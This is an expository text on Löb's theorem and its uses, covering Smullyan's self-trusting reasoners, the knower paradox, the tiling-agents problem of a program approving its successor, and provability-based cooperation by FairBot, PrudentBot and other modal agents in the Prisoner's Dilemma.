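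If f is the interpreter, the equation becomes "a is the result of running a". Evaluating a requires running a first, so a never stops. This is not a contradiction in a language that allows endless loops, because a program can have the empty type as long as it never returns a value.

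## Reasoners who trust themselves, from Smullyan's logicians (1986) to successor programs (2013)

The proof of Löb's theorem needs only the three derivability conditions and a suitable self-referential sentence, so it applies to anything that has both, possibly including a person's beliefs. Raymond Smullyan, a logician and puzzle writer, applied it to beliefs in a 1986 conference paper, *Logicians who reason about themselves*, and a 1987 book, *Forever Undecided*. In the book, □P means that the reasoner believes P now or will believe it at some time. Reflection, □P → P, becomes a kind of self-trust: "If I ever believe P, then P is true." Löb's theorem limits how much of this self-trust a reasoner can have, and the same limit applies to a program deciding whether to build another program that reasons as it does.

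### Smullyan's grades of reasoner

Smullyan sorted his reasoners by how much they know about their own beliefs. Each grade in the table has the abilities of the grades listed above it, and the conditions hold for all P and Q.

| Grade | What the reasoner adds | Counterpart in PA |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | believes every tautology, and believes Q whenever they believe P and P → Q | the rules of propositional logic |
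| Type 2 | believes □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q) | D2 |
| Type 3 | believes □P whenever they believe P | D1 |
| Type 4 | believes □P → □□P | D3 |
| Type G | believes □(□P → P) → □P | Löb's axiom |

Every type 4 reasoner knows that it is of type 4, so there is no need to define a further grade for reasoners who know this. Type 4 reasoners can prove about themselves whatever we can prove about all type 4 reasoners using propositional logic.

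The beliefs of a type G reasoner obey the laws of GL. Smullyan calls such reasoners modest, because they believe "if I ever believe P, then P is true" only when they already believe P. Type 4 reasoners need not be modest. Some can consistently believe that all their beliefs are true, as long as they don't also believe certain self-referential sentences. Smullyan shows that a type 4 reasoner is of type G exactly when, for every Q, there is some P for which they believe P ↔ (□P → Q), the sentence from Löb's proof.

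In PA, the diagonal lemma supplies self-referential sentences. Smullyan gets them from an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Let k be the sentence "this native is a knight". When the native asserts Q, a reasoner who believes the rules of the island believes k ↔ Q. So if the native says "You will never believe that I am a knight", the reasoner believes k ↔ ¬□k, which has the form of Gödel's sentence.

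### The cure that works if you believe in it

A type 4 reasoner with rheumatism is considering the island's mineral baths. The family doctor says that the cure is largely psychological and will work if the reasoner believes it will. Let C be "the cure will work". The reasoner trusts the doctor and so believes □C → C.

This doesn't seem to be a reason to believe C. The day after taking the baths, the reasoner worries that they have no evidence for the cure, and no evidence that they will ever come to believe in it. Then a native says: "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." The reasoner now believes k ↔ (□k → C), and can argue as follows:

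1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe his statement, □k → C.
2. I will also notice that I believe he is a knight, so I will believe □k. From these two beliefs I will conclude that the cure works. So □k → □C.
3. By what the doctor told me, □C → C. So □k → C.
4. That is exactly what the native said, so he is a knight.
5. Now I do believe that he is a knight, so by line 3 the cure will work.

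This is Löb's proof, with the native in place of the sentence ψ. The reasoner ends up believing in the cure, and if the doctor was right, the cure works. The argument uses only the reasoner's belief in the rules, so it holds even if the native isn't a knight or the island has no knights. A type G reasoner will believe in the cure as soon as they believe the doctor, even without the native.

The reasoner has learned nothing about rheumatism. The doctor's statement allowed the reasoner either to believe in the cure and be healed, or never to believe in it and stay ill. The argument rules out the second possibility, and would do so even if the doctor were wrong. The reasoner would then believe in a cure that might not work.

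Fear can be self-fulfilling too, and the reasoner only needs to be of type 1 and to notice their own beliefs. Suppose they believe "if I ever believe that I am consistent, I will become inconsistent". If they come to believe that they are consistent, they will notice this belief and conclude that they will become inconsistent. They now believe both that they are consistent and that they aren't, which makes them inconsistent, as they feared.

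### Believing in one's own consistency

A reasoner is inconsistent if they believe ⊥, so believing in one's own consistency means believing ¬□⊥. This seems much more modest than believing that all one's beliefs are true. Suppose a type 4 reasoner believes they are consistent and always will be, and a native tells them, "You will never believe that I am a knight."

The reasoner considers what would happen if they came to believe that the native is a knight. They would believe his statement that they don't believe he is a knight. They would also notice that they do believe it, and this would make them inconsistent. Since they are sure they will never be inconsistent, they conclude that they will never believe he is a knight. That is what he said, so they come to believe that he is a knight. They then notice that they believe this, which makes his statement false, so they also conclude that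 he is not a knight and are now inconsistent.

A reasoner with less self-knowledge gets into trouble only by assuming more about themselves, and the trouble is milder. When a type 1 reasoner hears the same statement, this argument doesn't show that believing in their own consistency does any harm. If they believe that they never make mistakes, they will come to believe that the native is a knight and also that they don't believe this. Smullyan calls such a reasoner "peculiar". The second belief is false, but it doesn't contradict the first. Because a type 4 reasoner notices every belief they hold, assuming only their own consistency leads them to a contradiction.

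The reasoner may still be consistent as long as they don't believe that they are, and an observer can know that they are consistent. A reasoner is stable if, whenever they believe that they believe something, they do believe it. A stable reasoner who believes □⊥, that they are inconsistent, also believes ⊥, and so is inconsistent. A consistent, stable reasoner of type G can therefore never decide whether they are consistent, which is the predicament the title of *Forever Undecided* refers to.

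### The paradox of the knower

Knowledge, unlike belief, must be true. Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, showed that this can turn the reasoner's predicament into a contradiction. They started from the surprise examination puzzle, in which a teacher announces an exam on a day the students cannot know in advance, and reduced it to a single self-referential sentence. De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, state it as "We know that this statement is false".

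Write KP for "we know that P", and let D be a sentence with D ↔ K¬D. The argument is short:

1. K¬D → ¬D, because whatever we know is true.
2. If D holds, then K¬D holds, and so by line 1 ¬D holds. Therefore ¬D.
3. We have just derived ¬D from line 1 and the construction of D. If we know both of these, and know what follows from them, then K¬D.
4. By the construction of D, it follows that D, which contradicts line 2.

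If we read K as provability in PA, the argument stops at line 3, even though line 1 is true if PA is sound. PA proves the equivalence that defines D, and provability is closed under logical consequence, so we can reach line 2 and conclude ¬D. But our reasoning relies on the soundness of PA, which PA can't prove. On this reading, D is the sentence "This sentence is refutable", which is false although PA cannot refute it.

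So it is harmless to assume that whatever we know is true. The contradiction comes from the further assumption that we know this principle, at least for the sentence ¬D:

K(K¬D → ¬D).

Montague generalised the argument in 1963. Tworak notes in *The Knower Paradox* that it works in any theory that contains Robinson's Q, a very weak theory of arithmetic, and a formula for knowledge that obeys a few elementary principles.

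Someone who believes D ↔ □¬D, and also believes that ¬D would be true if they believed it, will come to believe both ¬D and D. It is consistent for such a person to exist, since a person can have contradictory beliefs. But nobody can know a contradiction, because what we know is true, so the same assumptions about knowledge are inconsistent.

In one of Smullyan's versions, the native says, "You will never correctly believe that I am a knight". To believe something correctly is to believe it when it is true, so this gives k ↔ ¬(k ∧ □k). On the right-hand side, k also occurs outside the box, and the equation has no solution in GL. A contradiction follows even if the reasoner is only of type 1. Smullyan concludes that if the rules of the island hold and the reasoner believes them, no native can say this to the reasoner.

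One proposed solution to the knower paradox treats "we know that" as a logical operator like "not", instead of as a property of sentences with code numbers, so the diagonal lemma doesn't apply. But *Languages with Self Reference II* argues that this apparent advantage disappears once the language has other means of self-reference. Smullyan's natives, for example, create the equivalence simply by talking.

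C. Anthony Anderson divided knowledge into levels, so that we can know at one level that our knowledge at the level below is true. This resembles the tower PA+n, where each theory proves the consistency of the one before. Poggiolesi, in *Three Solutions to the Knower Paradox*, argues that Anderson's solution rests on an incorrect argument. She prefers a solution inspired by Smullyan, which reads a logic of provability as a logic of knowledge. With GL, we then know "if we know P, then P is true" only when we already know P.

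That is a good account of what someone can prove from fixed axioms, because Löb's theorem gives an independent reason for the restriction. It is a less convincing account of the everyday word "know". Most people would say they know that knowledge implies truth, even for sentences they have never considered, and the only reason to deny this seems to be that accepting it leads to the paradox.

### Are there any such reasoners?

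No real person is of type 4, or even of type 1, because there are infinitely many tautologies and nobody believes them all. We also have many beliefs we never notice. Smullyan admits that his assumptions require something like immortality, and suggests imagining a reasoner programmed to reach every consequence eventually.

Any particular result needs little of this idealisation. The argument about the cure has five steps, and someone who follows them has made the inferences and noticed the beliefs that the argument needs. It doesn't matter that this person fails to believe some tautology with a million symbols.

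A more serious problem is that Smullyan's reasoners never give up a belief. He counts a reasoner as inconsistent if all the beliefs they have ever held or ever will hold are jointly inconsistent, so anyone who changes their mind about a plain matter of fact counts as inconsistent. Real people give up beliefs when they run into trouble. On the island, the sensible belief to give up is the belief in its rules, as Smullyan recommends. But G ↔ ¬□G is a theorem of PA, so PA offers no way to give it up.

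As a theory of belief, GL also has the odd consequence that a consistent reasoner of type G can't believe, of any sentence, that they will never believe it. Yet most of us are confident that we will never believe 0 = 1. This consequence is more plausible if we separate "never" from "not so far". Smullyan describes reasoners with perfect memories who, for every day on which they did not believe P, come to believe that they did not believe P on that day. Similarly, PA can prove of each number that it does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, but it can't prove that no number does.

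The objection shows that GL describes human psychology poorly. People are confident of their own consistency without believing everything, partly because they don't reason far enough and partly because they revise their beliefs. But the objection is much weaker against a program that works through the proofs of PA one after another and acts on what it finds. Such a program has fixed axioms, never retracts a theorem, and eventually derives every consequence of its axioms.

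### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a program of this kind in a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" is a pattern in which each program builds another with the same goals and the same way of making decisions.

Suppose a program A takes an action only if it finds a PA proof that the action is good. One of its options is to build a successor, B, which follows the same rule but is faster and can find longer proofs. A therefore can't predict what B will do, and would have to approve B on general grounds.

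For each action b that B might take, let P_b be the sentence "if B does b, the outcome is good". To approve B, A has to prove P_b for every b. The natural argument is:

1. Suppose that B does b.
2. B acts only on proofs, so PA proves P_b. That is, □P_b.
3. Therefore P_b is true, and the outcome is good.

Lines 1 and 2 follow from B's source code. Line 3 uses reflection for P_b, □P_b → P_b, which A needs for every action that B might take. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P_b → P_b only if it proves P_b. So A can approve B's future actions only if PA can already prove, without assuming that B is reliable, that each of them would be good. A would then have to check every action itself, which is the work it was meant to delegate to B.

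It is tempting to think that A could at least rule out the worst actions. Let b be an action that PA proves to be disastrous, and suppose that B does b if and only if it finds a proof of P_b. Since b is disastrous, "if B does b, the outcome is good" just means that B doesn't do b. And B doesn't do b exactly when PA doesn't prove P_b. PA can verify all of this, so it proves

P_b ↔ ¬□P_b.

P_b is therefore a Gödel sentence. If PA is consistent, B will never do b, but A can't prove that B won't, so A can't approve B.

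The problem arises even when B is not a new or better program. If A is deciding whether to keep itself running until tomorrow, then tomorrow's A is the successor, and the same argument fails at the same line. The problem also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. To approve a version of itself with a slightly different proof search, the machine would naturally try to prove that the new version will also make only useful changes, which requires the premise that whatever the new version proves is true.

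Weakening the rule so that a program acts if it can prove "if PA is consistent, this action is good" leaves the same obstacle one theory higher. The weaker rule is the same as acting on proofs in PA+1, and if B follows it too, A needs reflection for PA+1 inside PA+1. If the program instead assumes the consistency of its entire system, including this assumption, the system proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

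People don't act only on proofs from a fixed list of axioms, and it is reasonable to doubt that a capable AI would. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used proof as a simple case that permits exact results. The obstacle they found blocks one natural way of justifying safe successors, but it does not show that such successors are impossible.

### Successors with weaker theories

A can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory than B. Suppose A uses PA+1, B uses PA, and the goal is that a certain disaster never happens. P_b then has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, and PA can prove that if PA is consistent, reflection holds for such a sentence. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so A can approve B. For goals of a more complicated form, consistency alone isn't enough, and A needs the relevant reflection principles for PA as axioms.

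But B uses PA, so it can't approve a successor that also uses PA. If the first program uses PA+10, it can approve one that uses PA+9, and so on down to PA, which makes ten successors in all. Each has a weaker theory than the one that built it, even if it runs on better hardware. We might start with a theory that proves the consistency of every PA+n. The first program can then choose any n for its successor, however large, but only n more successors can follow that one.

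In 2013, Benja Fallenstein described a way to construct a sequence of theories that never runs out. One version uses ZFC, the standard theory of sets. Let Tₙ be PA with the extra axiom "If no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent." Assume that ZFC is consistent. For any particular n, PA proves that no number up to n encodes such a proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. All the theories are also sound. A program that uses T₀ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₁ for the goal of avoiding a disaster, that successor can approve one that uses T₂, and so on forever.

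This shows that the descent needn't end, but it isn't much of a solution, because the theories still get weaker. Each program's trust in the next also depends on a condition about set theory unrelated to the programs' purpose, and no program can prove that all the theories in the sequence are consistent.

### Keeping the same theory

A simple way for A and B to use the same theory is for B to show A each proof before acting. A can check the proof line by line and then believe its conclusion, which requires no reflection. But A must then approve every action, and may be too slow to read the proofs that B was built to find. Another option is to use a weaker arithmetic. Some weak theories prove their own consistency, at least for a restricted kind of proof, but they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

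Fallenstein found a more useful method. Add a new symbol κ to PA, standing for some unspecified natural number, and for every formula P(κ) add the axiom

(κ > 0 ∧ □P(κ)) → P(κ − 1).

Here □ means provability in the enlarged theory itself. The theory can therefore rely on its own proofs, but each time it does, κ drops by one.

The new axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are trivially true. If κ is 1, they require that everything the theory proves is true when κ is 0, which holds because the axioms are true in that case. The same reasoning then shows that they are true if κ is 2, and so on.

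Suppose that each program acts only on a proof that there will be no disaster in the next κ steps, counting from the moment it acts, and shuts down harmlessly if it finds no proof. A must decide whether to build B, which would take over after one step. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, A first checks that building B causes no disaster in the current step. B will act only if the theory proves that there will be no disaster in the κ steps after the current one. By the new axiom, A can conclude that there will be none in the first κ − 1 of those steps. Together with the current step, that makes κ steps, so A can approve B. For the same reason, B can approve a successor that uses the same theory.

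Since the proof holds for every value of κ, an observer who trusts the theory can see that the disaster never happens. The programs can't prove this themselves, because if the theory could prove κ > 0, it would also prove its own consistency.

The method works for goals of avoiding something at every step, but not for goals such as pressing a button at some future time. "Someone presses the button within κ steps" is false when κ is 0, so no program can prove that its plan achieves this for an unspecified κ.

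Unlimited self-trust would be worse here, as Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox illustrates. Suppose the programs in an endless chain reason in a theory that proves all of its own reflection principles. Each program may press a button or leave it to its successor, as long as it can prove that the button will eventually be pressed. Each reasons that its successor will also act only on such a proof, concludes that the button will be pressed, and leaves the job to the successor. Every program does this, so none ever presses the button.

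### Approximate self-trust

Programs could also act on probabilities instead of proofs, but probabilities have self-referential problems too. Let S be equivalent to "this program gives S a probability below 30%". If the program gives S a probability of 30% and knows this exactly, it can deduce that S is false. If it gives S 29% and knows this, it can deduce that S is true.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains Paul Christiano's approach, which lets a program know its own probabilities only approximately, though as closely as we like. Suppose S is the sentence "The program gives S a probability below 30%." The program can give S a probability of 30% while being unsure whether the exact figure is slightly above or slightly below. It gives a 30% chance that the figure is below, which matches the probability it gives S. A fixed-point theorem shows that such an assignment of probabilities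 exists for all sentences at once, but it doesn't provide a way to compute one. When the explanation was written, nobody had worked out whether the approach would let a program approve its successor.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a method called logical induction, which a computer can carry out in principle. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes it as a program that sets a price for every arithmetical sentence each day, as if the sentences were stocks, while slow deduction reveals more and more theorems. The prices serve as probabilities. The defining condition is that no trader who uses a polynomial-time strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

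Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future prices. Conditional on its price for P being above 90% on some later day, it gives P a probability of roughly 90% or more today, and the error shrinks towards zero as the days pass. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy P too cheaply under that condition and profit without limit.

This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor never becomes certain that everything it will come to believe is true. If PA is sound, the price of "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But the inductor becomes nearly certain of more limited claims. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1. The price of a sentence like S, which refers to its own price on the current day, approaches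 30%.

These guarantees hold only in the long run. The theorems don't give a day by which the errors will be small, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The self-trust theorem also covers the later prices of the same inductor, whereas a successor may be a different program that reasons differently. Even a successor with reliable probabilities needs a rule for choosing actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had extended their results to uncertain environments only very crudely, and they left open what rule a self-modifying program should follow if it acts on probabilities.

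## FairBot and modal agents, 2010 to 2014: cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem keeps a program from approving a successor that reasons as it does. But when two programs play a game and can read each other's source code, the same theorem can lead them to cooperate where standard game theory predicts they won't.

### Submitting a program instead of a choice

The game is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, once and without communicating. *Intuitive cooperation*, an informal introduction to the subject, uses these payoffs:

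| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2 each | Row 0, Column 3 |
| Row defects | Row 3, Column 0 | 1 each |

A player earns one more point by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 3 points instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

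Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that players who know each other to be rational should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In J. V. Howard's version of the argument, two such players will make the same choice, just as two good students doing the same sum will get the same answer. Each player gets a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so they should cooperate. The argument is controversial, because neither player's choice has any effect on the other's.

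In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code before it acts. Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 independently found a program that does well when the Prisoner's Dilemma is played this way. It cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, which it can reconstruct by the same trick as the Python program that prints itself. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

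Two CliqueBots get 2 points each. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out in 2004 that a pair of CliqueBots is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching alone. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1 point instead of 2.

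CliqueBot compares texts, so two programs that do exactly the same thing will defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code. Even the original inventors' programs would have failed to cooperate with each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee specified his by a formula of recursion theory (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*). One could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but someone would have to think of them all in advance.

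### FairBot and the regress

A program would do better to judge its opponent by what the opponent does than by how its code is written. It could run the opponent's code to see whether it cooperates, but if the opponent does the same, each run starts another and neither program ever acts.

We could also require, without running either program, that each cooperate if and only if the other does. This gives the equations p ↔ q and q ↔ p, which hold if both cooperate and also if both defect, so like the truth-teller, they don't determine an answer. If one program must copy its opponent and the other must do the opposite, the equations have no solution.

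In *AI cooperation in practice*, Vladimir Slepnev (2010) described two programs, A and B, that act on a proof about the opponent's action rather than on the action itself. Each has access to both programs' source code. A checks all proofs up to some enormous length and returns 1, for "cooperate", if it finds a proof that A and B return the same value. Otherwise it returns 0. B does the same, possibly with a different proof system and length limit. Slepnev offered a tentative proof that both programs return 1.

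FairBot is a simpler program based on the same idea. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and FB for FairBot. Then for every opponent X, PA proves

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

As defined here, FairBot searches through proofs of any length. If there were no proof, a real program with this rule would search forever and never defect. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore suppose that FairBot can consult an oracle that correctly determines whether PA proves a given sentence. Programs that stop searching at a fixed proof length need a more delicate argument, which researchers worked out later.

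To cooperate with another FairBot, FairBot needs a proof that the other one cooperates. The other cooperates only if there is a proof that the first does, so each seems to be waiting for the other, as in the simulation regress.

### Two FairBots cooperate

If both players submit the same text, the sentence FB(FB) is equivalent to its own provability. This makes it a Henkin sentence, so it is provable by Löb's theorem. But this argument only works if the two programs are identical, which was also CliqueBot's weakness. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the result and give a proof that also works for two programs written differently.

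Let FB₁ and FB₂ be two implementations of FairBot. Let A be the sentence "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and B the sentence "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁".

1. ⊢ A ↔ □B and ⊢ B ↔ □A, from the source code of the two programs.
2. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each part. This follows from D1 and D2.
3. ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by line 1.
4. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), by lines 2 and 3.
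5. ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves B, so FB₁ finds a proof of B and cooperates. PA also proves A, so FB₂ cooperates too. A FairBot written in BASIC will cooperate with one specified by a formula of recursion theory, provided PA can verify that both follow FairBot's rule.

The programs don't need to use the same axioms. Suppose FB₁ searches for proofs in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, and FB₂ searches in PA + □⊥, which adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both theories contain PA, so a PA proof of A ∧ B is enough to make both programs cooperate, and PA can prove this. Line 4 still holds with □ as provability in PA, so PA proves A ∧ B and both cooperate.

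### Why they don't both defect

At first sight, mutual defection seems just as consistent with the programs' rules. If PA proved neither A nor B, both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

We can rule out mutual defection only by showing that a proof of cooperation exists, which requires Löb's theorem. A reader of Slepnev's post thought there was a quicker way. The reader argued that if both searches fail, both programs return 0, so their values are equal, which the reader took to be the condition for returning 1. Slepnev replied that this confuses truth with provability. The programs return 1 only if they find a proof that their values are equal, and two programs can return equal values even if no such proof exists.

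The theorem leads to cooperation only because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. A program R with the roles reversed defects if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects. If two such programs meet, the five lines above still hold with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so both defect.

R does even worse against FairBot, scoring 0 points to FairBot's 3. R defects only if PA proves that FairBot defects, which would mean proving that PA has no proof that R cooperates. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that any sentence is unprovable, so R cooperates. But R cooperates because PA has no proof that FairBot defects, and PA can't prove that either. FairBot therefore finds no proof that R cooperates, and defects.

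### What FairBot's safety depends on

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, the opponent does cooperate, so no opponent can exploit FairBot. The argument also works under the weaker condition Levine states, that PA proves nothing false about what the two programs do.

Cooperation between FairBots doesn't depend on PA being sound. The proof of A ∧ B exists either way, and the programs cooperate once they find it. This is why the FairBot that reasons in PA + □⊥ can still cooperate with the one that reasons in PA+1, even though the axiom □⊥ is false.

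A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA + □⊥ is exploitable. Suppose its opponent cooperates if and only if the opponent finds a PA proof of 0 = 1. PA + □⊥ has the axiom that such a proof exists, so it proves that the opponent cooperates, and the FairBot cooperates. The opponent finds no such proof, so it defects.

### PrudentBot

Two trivial programs are useful for testing others. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone and DefectBot defects against everyone. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot gets 2 points, although it could have defected without risk and gotten 3.

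Whether this is a fault depends on what we think the game represents. Barasz and colleagues argue that people regularly "defect" against CooperateBots without hesitation. In their deliberately silly example, a person with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate into a form that would put the person in hospital, where it might cause a larger outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet no one would infect their friends to reward the virus for not mutating.

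The example works because people don't care what happens to the virus. Most people would hesitate to exploit a trusting person, but in that case the points leave out something they care about. As the authors acknowledge, someone who cared enough about viruses would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If only the points matter, defecting against CooperateBot is right.

The program they propose, PrudentBot (PB), cooperates with X if and only if it finds both

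- a PA proof that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- a PA+1 proof that X defects against DefectBot (DB).

The requirement about DefectBot excludes opponents that cooperate unconditionally. CooperateBot fails it, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3 points. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent cooperates.

It may seem strange that testing an opponent against DefectBot requires a stronger theory than PA. FairBot obviously defects against DefectBot, since if it cooperated, PA would have proved a falsehood. But this argument assumes that PA proves no such falsehood. By FairBot's rule, FB(DB) is equivalent to □DB(FB). PA refutes DB(FB), so

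⊢ FB(DB) ↔ □⊥.

To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA would have to prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency. PA+1 has this as an axiom.

People often miss this. One commenter on Slepnev's post thought that Slepnev's program could use the obvious argument about itself and would then get stuck in a contradiction. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* gives another proof of cooperation and records its author's surprise that such a simple match needs an assumption of consistency.

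If PrudentBot used PA for both requirements, no opponent that defects only for lack of a proof would pass the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against copies of itself. With PA+1 for that test, it cooperates with both.

### Calculating a match

FairBot's and PrudentBot's rules are equations about provability, so we can calculate what these programs do on the chain of worlds. As before, □P holds at a world if P holds at every lower world. A theorem of PA+1 is a sentence that PA proves to follow from ¬□⊥, so PrudentBot's rule becomes

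PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

In PrudentBot's match with FairBot, let p be "PrudentBot cooperates" and q be "FairBot cooperates". FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥, so the DefectBot test becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥). The boxed formula is a tautology, so FairBot passes, leaving p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. Every boxed formula is true at world 0, so p and q are both true there. They are therefore both true at world 1, and so on for every later world.

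CooperateBot trivially meets PrudentBot's first requirement. Since CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, the DefectBot test becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which simplifies to □□⊥. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 upward.

The table gives the action of the first program in each match, with C for "cooperates" and D for "defects".

| Match | Equation | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Outcome | Weakest theory in the tower that proves it |
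|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | p ↔ □p | C | C | C | both cooperate, 2 points each | PA |
| FairBot against DefectBot | p ↔ □⊥ | C | D | D | both defect, 1 point each | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | p ↔ □q, q ↔ □p | C | C | C | both cooperate, 2 points each | PA |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | p ↔ □□⊥ | C | C | D | PrudentBot defects and gets 3 points, CooperateBot gets 0 | PA+2 |
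| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | p ↔ □p | C | C | C | both cooperate, 2 points each | PA |

The actual outcome is the one that holds from some world upward. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent.

The chain also shows that Slepnev's original rule is equivalent to FairBot's when proof length is unlimited, as *Is there only one FairBot?* observes. His rule is p ↔ □(p ↔ q), where p is the program's action and q is its opponent's. A program with this rule cooperates at a world exactly when it and its opponent acted alike at every lower world. It cooperates at world 0 and keeps cooperating as long as its opponent does. Once the opponent defects at some world, the two have acted differently, so the program defects at every higher world. FairBot does the same, because it cooperates at a world exactly when its opponent cooperated at every lower one.

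### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues define a general class of programs for which this calculation works. A modal agent X decides what to do using a fixed formula φ about what its opponent Z does against X and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ. For every Z, PA must prove

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)),

where φ is modalized in all its variables. So X can respond only to what PA proves about its opponent's actions, and not to the actions themselves or to the text of the opponent's code.

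A modal agent whose rule mentions no simpler agents has rank 0. FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot all have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its rule mentions DefectBot. Agents may refer only to agents of lower rank, so every chain of references ends.

When two modal agents play each other, their formulas determine the outcome. Suppose that X and Y both have rank 0, with formulas φ and χ. Then X(Y) ↔ φ(Y(X)) and Y(X) ↔ χ(X(Y)), and substituting one into the other gives

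p ↔ φ(χ(p)), with p for X(Y).

The right-hand side is modalized, so by the fixed point theorem the equation has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. For agents of higher rank, we first work out the matches against the simpler agents and substitute the results. The programming language and the details of the proof search do not affect the outcome. Barasz and colleagues wrote a program that calculates these outcomes and used it to check their results.

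Modal agents also treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they act alike against everyone. CliqueBot can't be a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but not with a rewritten version that PA proves equivalent.

### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

PrudentBot's use of DefectBot looks ad hoc. But Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent of rank 0, which considers only how its opponent responds to it, cannot both cooperate with FairBot and take advantage of CooperateBot.

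Suppose that X has rank 0, with formula φ, and that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only on a proof, so PA proves X(FB). By D1, PA also proves □X(FB), which is equivalent to FB(X). So PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. Since φ depends only on what the opponent does against X, PA proves

X(FB) ↔ φ(⊤) and X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤),

where CB is CooperateBot. PA proves X(FB), so it proves X(CB) too, and X cooperates with CooperateBot.

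FairBot's cooperation, unlike CooperateBot's, depends on what X does. But once PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, X can detect this difference only by checking what its opponent would do against some other program.

*Is there only one FairBot?* asks how many different rank 0 agents are unexploitable and cooperate with copies of themselves. One reader replied that if the agent's formula has no box inside another box, FairBot is the only one. There are four unexploitable agents of this simple kind, and the other three defect against their own copies. With nested boxes there are more. Let D2Bot be the program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates:

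X(Z) ↔ □□Z(X).

If PA is sound, the opponent really does cooperate, so D2Bot is unexploitable. It also cooperates with its own copies, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot and D2Bot cooperate with each other, but PrudentBot defects against D2Bot. Against DefectBot, D2Bot's rule reduces to □□⊥, so proving that it defects there requires PA+2. PrudentBot searches only for a proof in PA+1 and finds none. PrudentBot and D2Bot then both defect, so PrudentBot gets 1 point, whereas FairBot gets 2 against D2Bot. Arbital's *Modal combat* states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, but this match is a counterexample if "dominates" means doing at least as well against every opponent.

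Barasz and colleagues had noted that PrudentBot could use a stronger theory for the DefectBot test. With PA+2 it would cooperate with D2Bot and remain unexploitable, because it would still need a PA proof that its opponent cooperates. But we can always add another box to the opponent's rule, so whichever theory PA+n PrudentBot uses, some unexploitable program that is willing to cooperate will fail the test.

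### Three obstacles to a best agent

No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. Such an opponent has to recognise X's source code, which modal agents can't do, so this argument doesn't rule out a best modal agent. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding one.

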